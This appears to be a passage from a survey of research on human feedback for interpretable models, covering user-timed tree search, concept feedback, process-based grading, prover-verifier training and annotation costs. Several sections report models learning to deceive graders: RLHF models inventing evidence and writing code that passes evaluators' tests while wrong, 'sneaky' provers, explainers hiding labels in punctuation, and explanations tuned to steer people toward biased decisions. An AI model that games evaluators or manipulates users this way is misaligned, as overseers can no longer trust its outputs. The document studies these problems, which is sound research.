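People can trace a decision tree by hand but not a neural network. For a network, the method fits a small tree to the network's outputs on inputs close to x and times people on that tree. If the network gives nearly all the nearby inputs the same label, there is no useful tree to fit, and x gets the maximum score. With b as the share of inputs near the boundary between labels, the prior becomes

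p(M) ∝ b · (average HIS near the boundary) + (1 − b) · max-RT

Suppose the cap is again 60 seconds and people need 20 seconds per tree. A network with 30% of inputs near the boundary scores 0.3 × 40 + 0.7 × 60 = 54, and one with 10% scores 58. The second network scores better even though its trees are no easier to read. Lage and colleagues tested this version only in simulations, without timing anyone.

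### Choosing which model to test next

Training hundreds of models takes little computing, but measuring each value of the prior requires a user study. For each dataset in their experiments with people, the researchers trained 500 decision trees with varied settings. One dataset describes mushrooms that are either edible or poisonous, and the other contains census records of people who earn more or less than $50,000 a year. Trees had to reach 95% accuracy on the mushroom data, where the best possible was 100%, and 80% on the census data, where the best possible was 83%. The researchers could therefore accept a tree that was up to five percentage points less accurate on the mushroom data, or three on the census data, if people read it faster.

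A Gaussian process then estimates the response time for each untested tree. This statistical method predicts unknown values from known ones, and its predictions are more certain for cases similar to those already measured. Trees count as similar here if they give similar importance to the same features. The next tree to test is the one with the lowest value of

a(M) = μ(M) − κσ(M)

where μ is the predicted response time, σ is the uncertainty of the prediction and κ sets how much the uncertainty counts. Lage and colleagues used κ = 1. The numbers in this table are invented.

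| Tree | Predicted time | Uncertainty | a(M) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 seconds | 2 seconds | 18 |
| B | 23 seconds | 8 seconds | 15 |

People test tree B next. Its predicted time is longer than A's, but the prediction is so uncertain that B could be much faster. If κ were below 0.5, they would test A first. A search that always picked the tree with the lowest predicted time might keep testing slight variations of one tree and never try a very different one.

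The researchers first ran the search with four proxies in place of people: the number of nodes (the questions and final answers in a tree), the number of features used, the average length of the path to an answer and the average number of different features along that path. The best model by one proxy could rank much lower by another. The search found better models when it used the right proxy on a few inputs than when it used the wrong one on 1,000. This supports timing people on a handful of examples, even though the measurements are noisy.

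### Ten rounds with people

Nine machine-learning researchers took part in the mushroom experiment and seven in the census experiment. In each round, they answered eight questions about one tree. For each question, they read an example's feature values and worked out which label the tree would give it. Average response times fell over the ten rounds on both datasets, to about the same level as for the trees that scored best on the proxies.

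Although the search never used the proxies, it led to trees with few nodes and short paths on the mushroom data, and to trees with few features on the census data. Lage and colleagues conclude that different properties matter to people on different datasets. That is plausible, but each result comes from a single run with fewer than ten people, and the differences in response time were not statistically significant.

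Participants answered more than 85% of the questions correctly, so they were not just clicking faster. They could have become faster with practice, because the same people took part in every round. To check this, one person took the same quiz ten times and became about two seconds faster, a small gain compared with the one in the main experiment. But one person's result is weak evidence against a practice effect in the whole group.

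A pilot study on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small online tasks for pay, was too noisy to use. The researchers needed new people for each tree because earlier participants were hard to bring back. The mean response time was 31.6 seconds (standard error about 3) among 33 people for one tree, and 30.9 seconds (standard error about 2) among 24 people for another with longer paths. The medians were in the opposite order, at 26.9 seconds for the first tree and 30.3 for the second. A full experiment with groups of this size would have cost about $1,000. Lage and colleagues recommend testing models with their intended users, who are likely to know the task better and be more patient.

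*A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025) tested explanations of agents trained by trial and error. People who took longer were slightly more accurate (a correlation of 0.325), so a search that rewards quick answers should at least reject models that people often predict wrongly.

Another way to reduce the need for user studies is to train a predictor of people's judgments. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) describes a predictor trained on human feedback about mathematical formulas. A program then uses this predictor to score new formulas during its search. *Model Learning with Personalized Interpretability Estimation (ML-PIE)* (2021) adapts the predictor to one user during the search, using that user's feedback on the formulas whose predictions are least certain.

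### Asking whether a concept makes sense

Lage and Doshi-Velez (2020), in *Learning Interpretable Concept-Based Models with Human Feedback*, ask for feedback that is more specific than response times. People give it while the model is still being built, rather than correcting its concepts after training. They work with data such as medical records, which contain hundreds of detailed codes for diagnoses and drugs. A doctor would rather think about "anxiety" than about each code separately, so their model first converts the codes to concepts:

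cⱼ = 1 if Σᵢ Aᵢⱼ xᵢ ≥ 1, and 0 otherwise

Here xᵢ is how often code i occurs in a patient's record, and Aᵢⱼ is 1 if code i belongs to concept j. A patient with a single code for generalised anxiety therefore has the concept "anxiety". A logistic regression then predicts the outcome from the concepts.

The user starts each concept with one code, and the program proposes others for the user to accept or reject. Adding a code for insomnia to "anxiety" might improve the predictions, but a doctor would reject it because insomnia is a different condition. To avoid wasting questions, the program ranks the untested codes by how accurate the model would be with each one added and keeps the top 5%. Among these, it proposes the one most similar to codes the user has already accepted, counting codes as similar if they tend to appear in the same records. It refits the logistic regression after each accepted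 proposal.

Lage and Doshi-Velez tested this on restaurant reviews, predicting whether a restaurant has a good rating, and on records of patients with depression, predicting whether a doctor will prescribe a certain type of antipsychotic drug. They wrote the correct concept definitions themselves and simulated the user with a program. Concept accuracy in the table is how often the learned concepts agreed with those definitions on new data.

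| Method | Concepts, reviews | Predictions, reviews | Concepts, patients | Predictions, patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback on features | 70.7% | 78.0% | 77.8% | 60.6% |
| Concept labels for whole examples | 61.2% | 75.3% | 59.8% | 58.1% |
| Topic model with feedback | 59.6% | 81.1% | 64.8% | 61.1% |
| Neural network | – | 90.9% | – | 63.5% |
| Random forest | – | 93.5% | – | 67.0% |

Feedback on features gave the most accurate concepts after ten proposals per concept. But the predictions were worse than a random forest's, by 15.5 percentage points on the reviews and 6.4 on the patients. Part of this gap comes from using only the concepts the user thought of at the start.

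The simulated user also never made a mistake, and its answers came from the same definitions that the researchers used to score the concepts. A real doctor might accept a code that seems reasonable but makes the concept less accurate. Even with perfect feedback, a user who approves every code in a concept may still be unable to predict the model's output, which also depends on the weights that the logistic regression gives to the concepts.

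### Turning ratings into a reward

*Improving Prototypical Visual Explanations with Reward Reweighing, Reselection, and Retraining* (Li, Netzorg and colleagues, 2023) uses ratings to improve ProtoPNet. This image network compares parts of a picture with prototypes, which are patches from training images. It might classify a bird by comparing its wing with a stored one. But some prototypes match the background, and others match a head in one picture and a wing in another.

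Workers on Mechanical Turk saw heat maps of where a prototype matched a bird photograph and rated them from 1 to 5. The starting score depended on how much of the highlighted area was on the bird, and workers could add or subtract a point according to how characteristic the highlighted body part was. Six people rated each of 700 combinations of image and prototype, and the researchers used 500 of these to train a reward model, a network that predicts which of two heat maps people would rate higher. With r as the predicted reward, the probability that people prefer heat map a to heat map b is

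exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b)))

Pairing the 500 rated heat maps with one another gave about 49,000 comparisons for training. The reward model ordered 90% of new pairs correctly, although the researchers had left out pairs with similar ratings, which are the hardest to order.

They then changed the image network in three steps:

1. Reweighing moves a prototype pⱼ towards patches with high rewards by maximising Σᵢ r(xᵢ, pⱼ) / (λ‖zᵢ − pⱼ‖² + 1), where zᵢ is the patch of image xᵢ closest to the prototype and λ is a fixed setting. This barely helps a prototype that matches the background, because the closest patches are background too.
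2. Reselection replaces prototypes whose average reward is too low with randomly chosen patches that score above a higher threshold.
3. Retraining adjusts the whole network to the new prototypes, using its original loss.

The first two steps severely reduced accuracy because the rest of the network was still tuned to the old prototypes. With ResNet-50 as the underlying network, accuracy fell from 78.5% to 56.4%, then rose to 80.3% after retraining. Five of the six versions tested ended up more accurate than before, and the sixth lost 0.3 percentage points. The average reward rose from 0.47 to 0.60.

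The method aims to raise the reward, so a higher reward is weak evidence of better explanations. Li and colleagues also measured how much of each prototype's strongest response was on the bird, and the average rose from 73.2% to 86.8%. That measure doesn't use the reward model, but the rating instructions also began with overlap with the bird, so both measures could favour the same uninformative prototypes. People rated one image at a time, so they could not see whether a prototype matched a head in one image and a wing in the next, one of the faults the method was meant to fix. Ratings may also penalise textures that help the network but look meaningless to people.

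None of these measures required anyone to predict the network's output. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025), which studied a different setting, suggests that a high rating may not mean an explanation helps people. Language models rated explanations meant to teach people a strategy, and the higher-rated ones gave learners no advantage over working the strategy out for themselves. Short explanations by experts helped learners who had started with better scores.

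### Replacing people with a simulated student

Training on people's predictions directly would require a new user study after every change to the explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2020) offers an automated test, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher model. The student sees the teacher's explanations during training but not during testing. Good explanations should help the student agree with the teacher more often on new examples.

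Fernandes, Treviso and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Scaffold*, turned this test into a training objective. The teacher T stays the same, and training changes only the settings φ of the explainer, the program that produces its explanations. There are two connected problems:

θ*(φ) = the student settings θ that minimise L_sim(S_θ, T) + β · L_expl(E_S, E_φ)

φ* = the explainer settings φ that minimise L_sim(S_θ*(φ), T) on new examples

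L_sim measures how much the student's outputs differ from the teacher's, and L_expl measures how much the student's explanations E_S differ from the teacher's explanations E_φ. The student learns from the teacher's explanations, and the computer then adjusts the explainer so that a student trained on its explanations would make fewer mistakes. Training a student to completion after each adjustment would take too long, so the computer alternates single training steps for the student and the explainer.

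The explanations are saliency maps built from attention weights. A language model has many attention heads, each with its own set of weights, and the explainer learns how much each head should count. For a film-review classifier with 48 heads, students that learned from 500 reviews agreed with the teacher on 81.7% of new reviews without explanations, 83.0% with explanations that averaged all the heads equally, and 91.5% with those from the trained explainer. The gain was smaller for photographs, where agreement rose from 81.2% to 83.1% for students that learned from 2,250 images.

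Hiding the explanations during the test prevents the explainer from using them to pass the label to the student. In earlier work where the student also saw explanations in the test, some explainers learned to highlight only punctuation or common words as a code for the label. A student could decode this perfectly, but a person would learn nothing about the model from it.

A neural network is a strange substitute for a person because the student learned by matching its attention weights to hundreds or thousands of maps, which people can't do. Fernandes and colleagues found that the trained maps agreed better with human rationales for film reviews than the other automatic maps did, and three volunteers ranked the trained maps first for photographs. But the volunteers judged plausibility, by choosing the map closest to how they would explain a similar decision, and did not try to predict the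 teacher's output.

Results can also depend on which simulated reader researchers choose. *Self-CTRL* (2026) proposes scoring a language model's explanation by how well an outside simulator can use it to predict the model's behaviour. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) used five language models as simulators to test explanations from models trained to explain themselves. The trained explanations helped the weaker simulators but misled the stronger ones, because the explanations made specific, confident claims that were often wrong.

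### Simulating the decisions people make

More recent work tries to build simulated users that behave like people. In *CoAX*, Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) asked 20 students to think aloud while predicting a model's output from feature attributions. Students who saw signed scores, which show whether each feature counts for or against a label, added them up and often looked only at the largest. When the scores showed importance without direction, some students remembered similar examples, while others looked for patterns in the scores and mistakenly ignored the feature values. A few became confused and stopped using the explanations.

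The researchers turned these strategies into a model of memory, in which the influence of an earlier example x′ on a new prediction is

exp(−α · d(x, x′) − λ ln Δt)

Here d is the difference between the two examples, Δt is the time since the person saw x′, and α and λ set how quickly influence declines with difference and time. For example, if λ is 0.5, an example seen four minutes ago counts half as much as an equally similar one seen one minute ago. Rawshan and colleagues report that their model matched people's decisions better than standard machine-learning predictors did. They use the model to explore how people might respond to an explanation before running an expensive study, but not to train explanations.

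Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, trained explanations on a simulator of human decisions. Participants had to decide whether a person or a language model had written a short text. The explanations listed features to look for without stating an answer. In the first stage, 2,452 volunteers made 21,263 decisions with explanations from existing language models, and 51.3% of those decisions were correct, hardly better than guessing.

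The researchers trained a simulator on these decisions to predict what a person would answer after reading a given text and explanation. It correctly predicted 71.0% of individual decisions on new texts. They then had a language model write eight explanations for each text and gave each one the reward

r = max(1 + log q, −5)

where q is the simulator's probability that a person will answer correctly. The reward is 0.89 when q is 0.9, 0.31 when q is 0.5 and −1.30 when q is 0.1, so an explanation that is likely to mislead people costs more than an excellent one gains. Training favoured the explanations with the highest rewards in each group of eight, with penalties for length and for moving too far from the original model.

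In a new randomised experiment, people who saw the trained explanations had an estimated accuracy of 63.7%. This was 8 to 12% better than with the alternatives, which included training on an AI judge's preferences and training the language model to classify the texts correctly itself. The participants were real people, so the gain can't have come merely from the language model learning to exploit errors in the simulator.

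However, the method rewards correct decisions about the text, not correct predictions of what the model will do. An explanation can earn a high reward even if it has nothing to do with how the language model would classify the text. It could also hint at the answer through its choice of features, and people may then follow the model's judgment without understanding the evidence any better.

The same technique can steer people towards bad decisions. *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) used models of human behaviour to adjust feature attributions so that people would make a chosen decision. Adjusting them to encourage good decisions improved the joint performance of people and AI in most tasks, but adjusting them to encourage biased decisions made people's decisions significantly less fair to a protected group.

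## How does human feedback shape the explanations that language models write?

A language model can explain its answer in ordinary sentences, so readers don't have to learn how to interpret a heat map. But whereas a program calculates a feature attribution by a fixed rule, the model generates its explanation like any other text. Nothing ensures that the explanation mentions what determined the answer, even if it reads well.

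Some models write their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before the answer. Others answer first and then justify the answer in a post-hoc explanation. Reasoning that comes first can affect the answer, because the model uses the words it has already written to choose the next ones. Even so, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) caution in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* that most of the reasoning may happen in the network's internal activity, which people grading the written steps can't see, and that the steps need not match it.

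### Right answers with wrong steps

Uesato and colleagues trained a language model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems. With outcome-based feedback, the model learns only whether its final answer is right. With process-based feedback, it learns from individual steps, either by imitating solutions people wrote or by using people's grades on its own steps.

One math problem shows why the difference matters. It asks how many face masks Tyrion uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. A model trained only on final answers correctly gave 12, but its solution included the claim that "there are 2 days in a day". A program that compares final answers would give this solution full marks, although the explanation would confuse a student.

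To collect grades, the researchers showed annotators the problem, a correct solution and the model's solution, and asked them to mark the first step with a major mistake. The researchers counted every earlier step as correct, and that step and all later steps as incorrect, so one mark in a five-step solution produced five labels. After removing unreliable annotations, they had 9,856 labels on 1,560 solutions.

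They trained one reward model on these labels to predict the grade a step would get, and another only on whether the final answer was right. The system could then write 96 solutions to a problem and use either reward model to choose one. Separately, annotators looked for mistakes in solutions that had reached the right answer.

| Training | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|
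| Feedback on final answers only | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating human solutions | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Imitation, then choosing with the answer-trained reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation, then choosing with the step-trained reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The first two methods were about equally accurate, but the model trained only on answers more often made mistakes in its reasoning when its final answer was correct. The best system, which also used a reward model during training, lowered this rate to 3.4%, compared with 14.0% for the best earlier result. These rates are rough because annotators often disagreed. The 19.8% rate would be 7.9% if a mistake counted only when both annotators marked it, and 31.7% if one was enough.

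Surprisingly, the answer-trained reward model did nearly as well as the step-trained one. Its predictions agreed with people's step labels 85% of the time, but with the final-answer labels it had learned from, they agreed only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step is easier for the network than working out the answer. They warn against expecting the same result outside maths, because wrong steps in maths seldom lead to a right answer. In other settings a bad process can produce a good outcome, as when an assistant earns high satisfaction ratings by manipulating its users.

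### What 800,000 step labels achieved

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) collected far more human feedback on MATH, a harder set of problems. Annotators graded the steps of each solution in order and stopped at the first bad one. An acceptable step had to be correct, reasonable in context and limited to calculations that were easy to verify. It was graded "positive" if it made progress towards the solution and "neutral" if it did not. A correct step could therefore fail because its calculations were hard to check, so the grades partly reflected readability as well as correctness.

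The researchers collected 1,085,590 labels on 101,599 solutions. After they removed quality-control items and unfinished work, about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions remained for training. Before labeling, annotators had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of 30 test questions.

Most of the graded solutions had a wrong final answer but a high score from the current reward model. The reward model must have misjudged at least one step in such a solution, so a person's grades for it are especially informative. In a smaller experiment that used a large reward model in place of the annotators, selecting solutions this way made each label about 2.6 times as useful as choosing them at random.

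The score for a whole solution is the product of the probabilities that each step is correct, so one doubtful step is enough to give an otherwise good solution a low score. In an invented example, four steps with probabilities of 0.99, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.30 give a score of 0.25, while four steps at 0.95 give 0.81.

The system solved 78.2% of 500 test problems by choosing the highest-scoring solution among many. The researchers also tested the methods on 234 questions from recent science and maths exams, with 100 candidate solutions for each. The step-trained reward model chose a right answer for 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for an answer-trained one and 61.3% for taking the most common answer. The two reward models had learned from different solutions, but step grading also did better in the smaller experiment, where both learned from the same solutions.

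However, Lightman and colleagues did not retrain the model that wrote the solutions. The 78.2% came from choosing better among existing explanations, so it does not measure whether the model would learn to write clearer ones. They argue that step grading should encourage reasoning that people can interpret, but they did not test people's understanding.

### Replacing the graders

Later researchers have mostly tried to get step labels with less human annotation. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes automated labelling for maths and, for systems that take many actions to complete a task, estimating how good each action was from the final result. Its own method uses programs to check intermediate results against fixed rules. These programs need no step labels, whereas a reward model makes predictions that a language model may learn to exploit.

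Another replacement is a second language model. In *PRO-Step* (2026), the model QwQ-32B labelled the steps of a system that searches for documents and answers questions from them. The research team graded 50 of the system's attempts by hand and agreed with 84% of the labels. In an audit that appears to have used a stronger language model, agreement varied widely by type of step. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, it was 0.82 for answers, 0.52 for searches and only 0.12 for reasoning. The reasoning steps, which made up a tenth of the audit, had to provide "new useful information", which is a matter of opinion. They are also the steps most like an explanation, so automatic labels may be least dependable for the steps that most need to be readable.

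Checking proofs formally avoids matters of opinion but introduces other errors. *LeanPRM* (2026) pairs each step of a written proof with a line of code for Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. If Lean accepts the line, the step counts as correct. One step used the fact that x − y divides xᵐ − yᵐ, but its code named the theorem in a form that Lean's library did not accept. The system recorded a misapplied theorem, although the step was correct and a human grader could have recognised that.

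### Training against a weaker checker

Researchers can also use feedback directly to make solutions easy to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) first trained a model from the GPT-4 family solely to give correct answers to grade-school maths problems. Accuracy rose, but the model began to solve each problem in several ways at once, and its later solutions were largely unintelligible. Contractors, who had 45 seconds per solution, became slower and less accurate at judging whether a solution was correct.

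The researchers then trained the model, which they call the prover, together with a much smaller checker, the verifier. In the main experiments, the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's computing power in its initial training. Each round had two stages:

1. The verifier learned to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using problems with known answers.
2. The prover received instructions to be either "helpful" or "sneaky". A helpful prover earned rewards for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and a sneaky one for incorrect solutions that did.

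The next verifier also trained on solutions from the earlier provers, including the sneaky ones, so it had to learn to catch their tricks. With V′ as a solution's score minus the average for that problem, the reward was

R = V′ if V′ > 0 and the solution suits the role
R = −V′ if V′ > 0 and it does not
R = −1 if V′ ≤ 0

A helpful solution that scores 2 above average earns 2 if it is correct and −2 if it is wrong. But a correct solution that scores 1 below average earns −1, while a wrong one that scores 0.5 above average earns −0.5. The formula therefore sometimes gives a convincing wrong solution a higher reward than an unconvincing correct one. A version that put correctness first trained less well, possibly because helpful and sneaky solutions developed different styles and the verifier could tell them apart without checking the maths.

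The helpful prover became more accurate from round to round, and the contractors became faster and more accurate at checking its solutions. By the end, its solutions were as easy to check as the original model's and were correct much more often. But it was less accurate than the model trained on correctness alone, a gap that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. They suggest that less accuracy may be lost if one model solves the problem and another rewrites the solution for readers.

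The sneaky solutions became harder for people to catch, although the researchers acknowledge flaws in the design of that pilot study. Verifier size also affected the results. A verifier ten times smaller led to unstable training and weak solutions that were hard to read, while one as large as the prover led to accurate solutions that were still hard to read.

In this method, the feedback came from known answers and the verifier, and people only tested the result. Kirchner and colleagues also distinguish legibility, which lets a reader check whether a solution is right, from an account of how the model reached it. A clear proof is useful to a student even if the model found the answer another way, but it may not help anyone predict the model's behavior.

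It may also be better to keep graders from seeing a model's working during training. Kirchner and colleagues warn that training the working directly may limit accuracy and make a model more likely to hide its intentions. They propose instead training a separate model to turn the working into a readable proof.

### Approval of wrong answers

Most feedback on language models is less exact than a grade on one step of a maths solution. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge whole outputs, a reward model learns to predict their judgments, and the language model is trained to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. This works as intended only if people can recognise a good output.

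Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested what happens when people can't easily check a model's answers. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question on a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge a program and could run their own tests on it. Evaluators earned more for correct judgments and did not know whether the model had produced an output before or after RLHF.

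The researchers ran RLHF on the reading task with two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbot replies. They had too few human judgments of programs to train a third, so they rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. The students had checked programs in a similar way in a pilot study, writing an average of 2.4 simple tests each.

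| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' mistakes, before → after | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

The models were hardly more correct after RLHF, but evaluators approved their work more often. With the first reward model, evaluators choosing between two answers were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance.

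Evaluators' comments helped explain why. The reading models had learned to select or invent favourable evidence, and to make consistent arguments that relied on false claims or subtle errors about cause and effect. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and contained fewer of the errors people usually look for. Its faulty programs could pass every test an evaluator wrote.

Both language models had only 7 billion parameters, and the evaluators had little time. People with an hour and the full passage would presumably catch more errors. But developers also need many judgments quickly, and the reward model that did the most damage was trained on feedback from people who had no time limit.

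In the prover-verifier experiment, Kirchner and colleagues also rewarded persuasion, but they used known answers to penalise persuasive mistakes. When they rewarded the prover only for convincing the verifier, a pilot study found no significant improvement in how well people judged its solutions. Human approval is a much safer target when something independent of the reader also checks the answer.

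### Plausible explanations that predict the wrong thing

An explanation can also mislead when the answer is right and every fact in the explanation is true. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a BLT, a sandwich with bacon, in Casablanca. GPT-4 answered yes and explained that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people do not commonly eat pork. A reader would then expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but when asked, it answered that it is not.

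The researchers turned this idea into a measure. A language model wrote ten follow-up questions for each explanation, and people judged which answer, if any, the explanation implied. They could use common sense to fill gaps, but had to follow the explanation wherever it applied. Precision is the share of these implied answers that matches what the model actually gives:

precision = (1/|C*|) Σ 1[h(x′) = o(x′)]

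Here C* is the set of follow-up questions for which the explanation implies an answer, h(x′) is the answer people infer, o(x′) is the model's answer, and the bracket equals 1 when the two answers match and 0 otherwise. If an explanation implies answers to six of ten questions and the model gives five of those answers, precision is 5/6, or 83%.

On yes-or-no questions that require several facts, precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81–84% for GPT-4. Whether the explanation came before or after the answer made little difference. On a second task, where a model had to say which of two replies people would prefer, precision was 85–93%, but GPT-4 made the predictions instead of people.

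The most important result for human feedback is that people's ratings of how convincing an explanation was had almost no correlation with its precision (0.012). Disagreement between raters can't account for this, because different people's ratings of the same explanation had a correlation of 0.388. On this evidence, a developer who trains a model to write explanations that people like has no reason to expect people to predict the model better.

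The precision figures are harder to interpret because guessing would score 50% on yes-or-no questions. Chen and colleagues also collected predictions only with explanations present, so they couldn't measure how much the explanations helped. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* compares predictions made with and without explanations, using both people and language models as predictors.

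### Which form helps a predictor most?

In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth compared written reasoning with attributions put into words. Three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answered questions about a passage. GPT-5-mini, rather than people, then predicted each model's answer to a second question about the same passage, first without an explanation of the original answer and then with one.

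The table shows how much each form of explanation increased the share of predictions that exactly matched the model's answer. The ranges cover the three models.

| Explanation | Gain, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Reasoning written before the answer | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| The most influential sentence | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| That sentence with its most influential words | 8.1 to 8.9 |
| Explanation written after the answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
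| The most influential evidence, reworded by a language model | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| The most influential words alone | −1.1 to 0.6 |

Single words lacked the context a predictor needed. A fixed template that quoted the sentence was much more useful than fluent rewording. DeepSeek-R1, a second predictor, also gained most from reasoning written before the answer.

Much of that gain may have little to do with the particular model. Llama-3's reasoning improved predictions of its own answers by 24.0 points, but it also improved predictions of the other two models' answers by an average of 18.2 points. Step-by-step reasoning contains facts from the passage, which help a predictor work out the second answer for itself.

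This can backfire when the model makes a mistake. In one case, the model wrote in its reasoning that El Temür had supposedly poisoned a man named Kusala after a banquet with Tugh Temür. The second question asked who was thought to have killed Tugh Temür. Without the reasoning, GPT-5-mini correctly predicted that the model would name El Temür. With it, GPT-5-mini predicted "no answer", which was sensible given the reasoning but wrong.

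Hong and Roth leave open how closely these predictions resemble people's. A language model can process several paragraphs of reasoning at once, while a person may prefer the single sentence even if it contains less information.

### Matching explanations to attributions

If people's approval doesn't reveal whether an explanation reflects the model, developers can look for a signal inside the model. Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, trained models to write explanations that depend on the same words in the question as their answers do. The method needs no human labels:

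1. The model answers a multiple-choice question, and an attribution method scores how much each word in the question contributed to the answer.
2. The model writes five explanations, and the same method scores how much each word contributed to each explanation.
3. A program compares the two rankings of the words and picks the explanations that match the answer best and worst.
4. Training makes the best explanation more likely relative to the worst.

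The comparison uses the Spearman correlation,

1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (m(m² − 1))

where m is the number of words and dᵢ is the difference between word i's two ranks. Suppose four words rank 1, 2, 3, 4 for the answer and 2, 1, 3, 4 for the explanation. The squared differences add up to 2, so the correlation is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. A completely reversed ranking would give −1.

On one set of common-sense questions, training raised the average correlation for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 0.18 to 0.21, and the average for its worst explanations from 0.05 to 0.08. Accuracy changed by no more than 1.5% in the main tests. Training the model only to imitate the best explanations lowered the correlation to 0.11, so the contrast with bad explanations was essential. The gains carried over to other sets of questions, but the correlation was still weak after training.

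The gains did not carry over from one attribution method to another. A model trained to match LIME scores generally did not match integrated gradients scores any better, and the same was true in reverse. Admoni and colleagues also found that when the two methods ranked the same five explanations, they put the same one first only about 20% of the time. Two unrelated rankings of five would agree that often by chance, although the researchers describe the agreement as moderate. An explanation that matches one attribution may therefore be no closer to what drove the answer. Trained saliency maps have the same problem.

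This study used human ratings only to check readability. Three annotators rated 80 explanations for plausibility on a three-point scale, and the average rating was 2.92 before training and 2.88 after. The explanations still read well, but nobody tested whether users could predict the models better or knew when to trust them.

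## How much does human annotation cost, and how far can it be trusted?

The cost of human annotation depends on how long each example takes to annotate, whether the work requires an expert and how many examples the model needs. Developers may also have to pay for user studies and accept a less accurate model. Even expensive annotations can be poor, because people disagree about what matters in an example and the parts they mark may not contain enough information to justify the label.

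### How long does an annotation take?

Judging a single feature can be much quicker than labelling a whole example. In 2006, six graduate students and two employees of a technology company sorted documents by topic and decided whether single words would help to identify the topic. Judging a word took about a fifth as long as sorting a document. Most of them knew little about the topics, but on average they found 65% of the 20 most informative words. A program that had learned from 50 labelled documents found 38%.

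One participant often confused articles about company earnings with articles about acquisitions, yet she recognised 14 of the 20 best words for earnings. People can sometimes identify good evidence for a label they struggle to assign. Lack of context caused other mistakes, such as when a participant rejected "ct" because she did not realise it stood for "cents".

Judging words is a better use of time for some topics than for others. In simulated training with seven labelled documents, word judgments raised a classifier's F1 from 0.49 to 0.60 for telling baseball from hockey. Labelling 15 more documents instead, which takes about three minutes, raised it to 0.63. For news about Hurricane Mitch, word judgments raised F1 from 0.04 to 0.60, while labelling 15 more documents raised it only to 0.08.

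Asking experienced annotators for a rationale along with a label may add very little time. In a 2016 study, workers on Mechanical Turk judged whether web pages were relevant to a search. One version of the task also required them to copy two or three sentences from the page to support their decision. Workers who completed at least 20 tasks needed only two seconds more for this version, but only 8% of workers reached 20 tasks, and everyone was slower at the start. *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing* (Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues, 2020) also concludes that experienced workers need almost no extra time. Zaidan's annotators, who highlighted phrases in film reviews, took about twice as long as they would have for labels alone.

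Asking workers for a rationale also improved their labels. A single worker was right 80% of the time with a rationale and 65% without one. Combining the answers of five workers raised accuracy to 92% with rationales and 86% without. Having to find a supporting passage may make people read more carefully, so rationales can be worth collecting even if no model trains on them.

Recent timings from medicine cover a wider range. In *EAUWSeg* (2025), a dermatologist with more than ten years' experience marked skin lesions both pixel by pixel and with a simplified polygon. For *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (2025), radiologists explained X-rays aloud, producing one to two pages of text per case. For *GazeXPErT* (2026), expert readers marked lesions on cancer scans while an eye tracker followed their gaze. A program proposed a box near where they had last looked.

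| Task | Annotators | Year | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge whether one word is relevant to a topic | 8 people, mostly students | 2006 | 2.8 seconds |
| Label one document by topic | the same 8 people | 2006 | 14.3 seconds |
| Judge whether a web page is relevant | experienced crowd workers | 2016 | 27 seconds |
| Judge the page and copy a supporting passage | experienced crowd workers | 2016 | 29 seconds |
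| Mark a skin lesion with a simplified polygon | 1 dermatologist, 20 images | 2025 | 10 seconds |
| Mark a skin lesion pixel by pixel | 1 dermatologist, 20 images | 2025 | 55 seconds |
| Explain a chest X-ray aloud | radiologists | 2025 | 7–12 minutes of audio |
| Mark all lesions on a cancer scan, with eye tracking | expert readers | 2026 | 191 seconds (median) |

The X-ray figure counts only recorded speech, not the time spent correcting transcripts. On the cancer scans, the median time per lesion was 0.81 seconds, because the program proposed each box and copied it to neighbouring slices of the scan. The readers adjusted about 19% of the boxes they accepted. An outline of a lesion records where the disease is, but the doctor may have used other information to diagnose it. Of the medical timings, only the one for spoken explanations measures how long people took to give their reasons.

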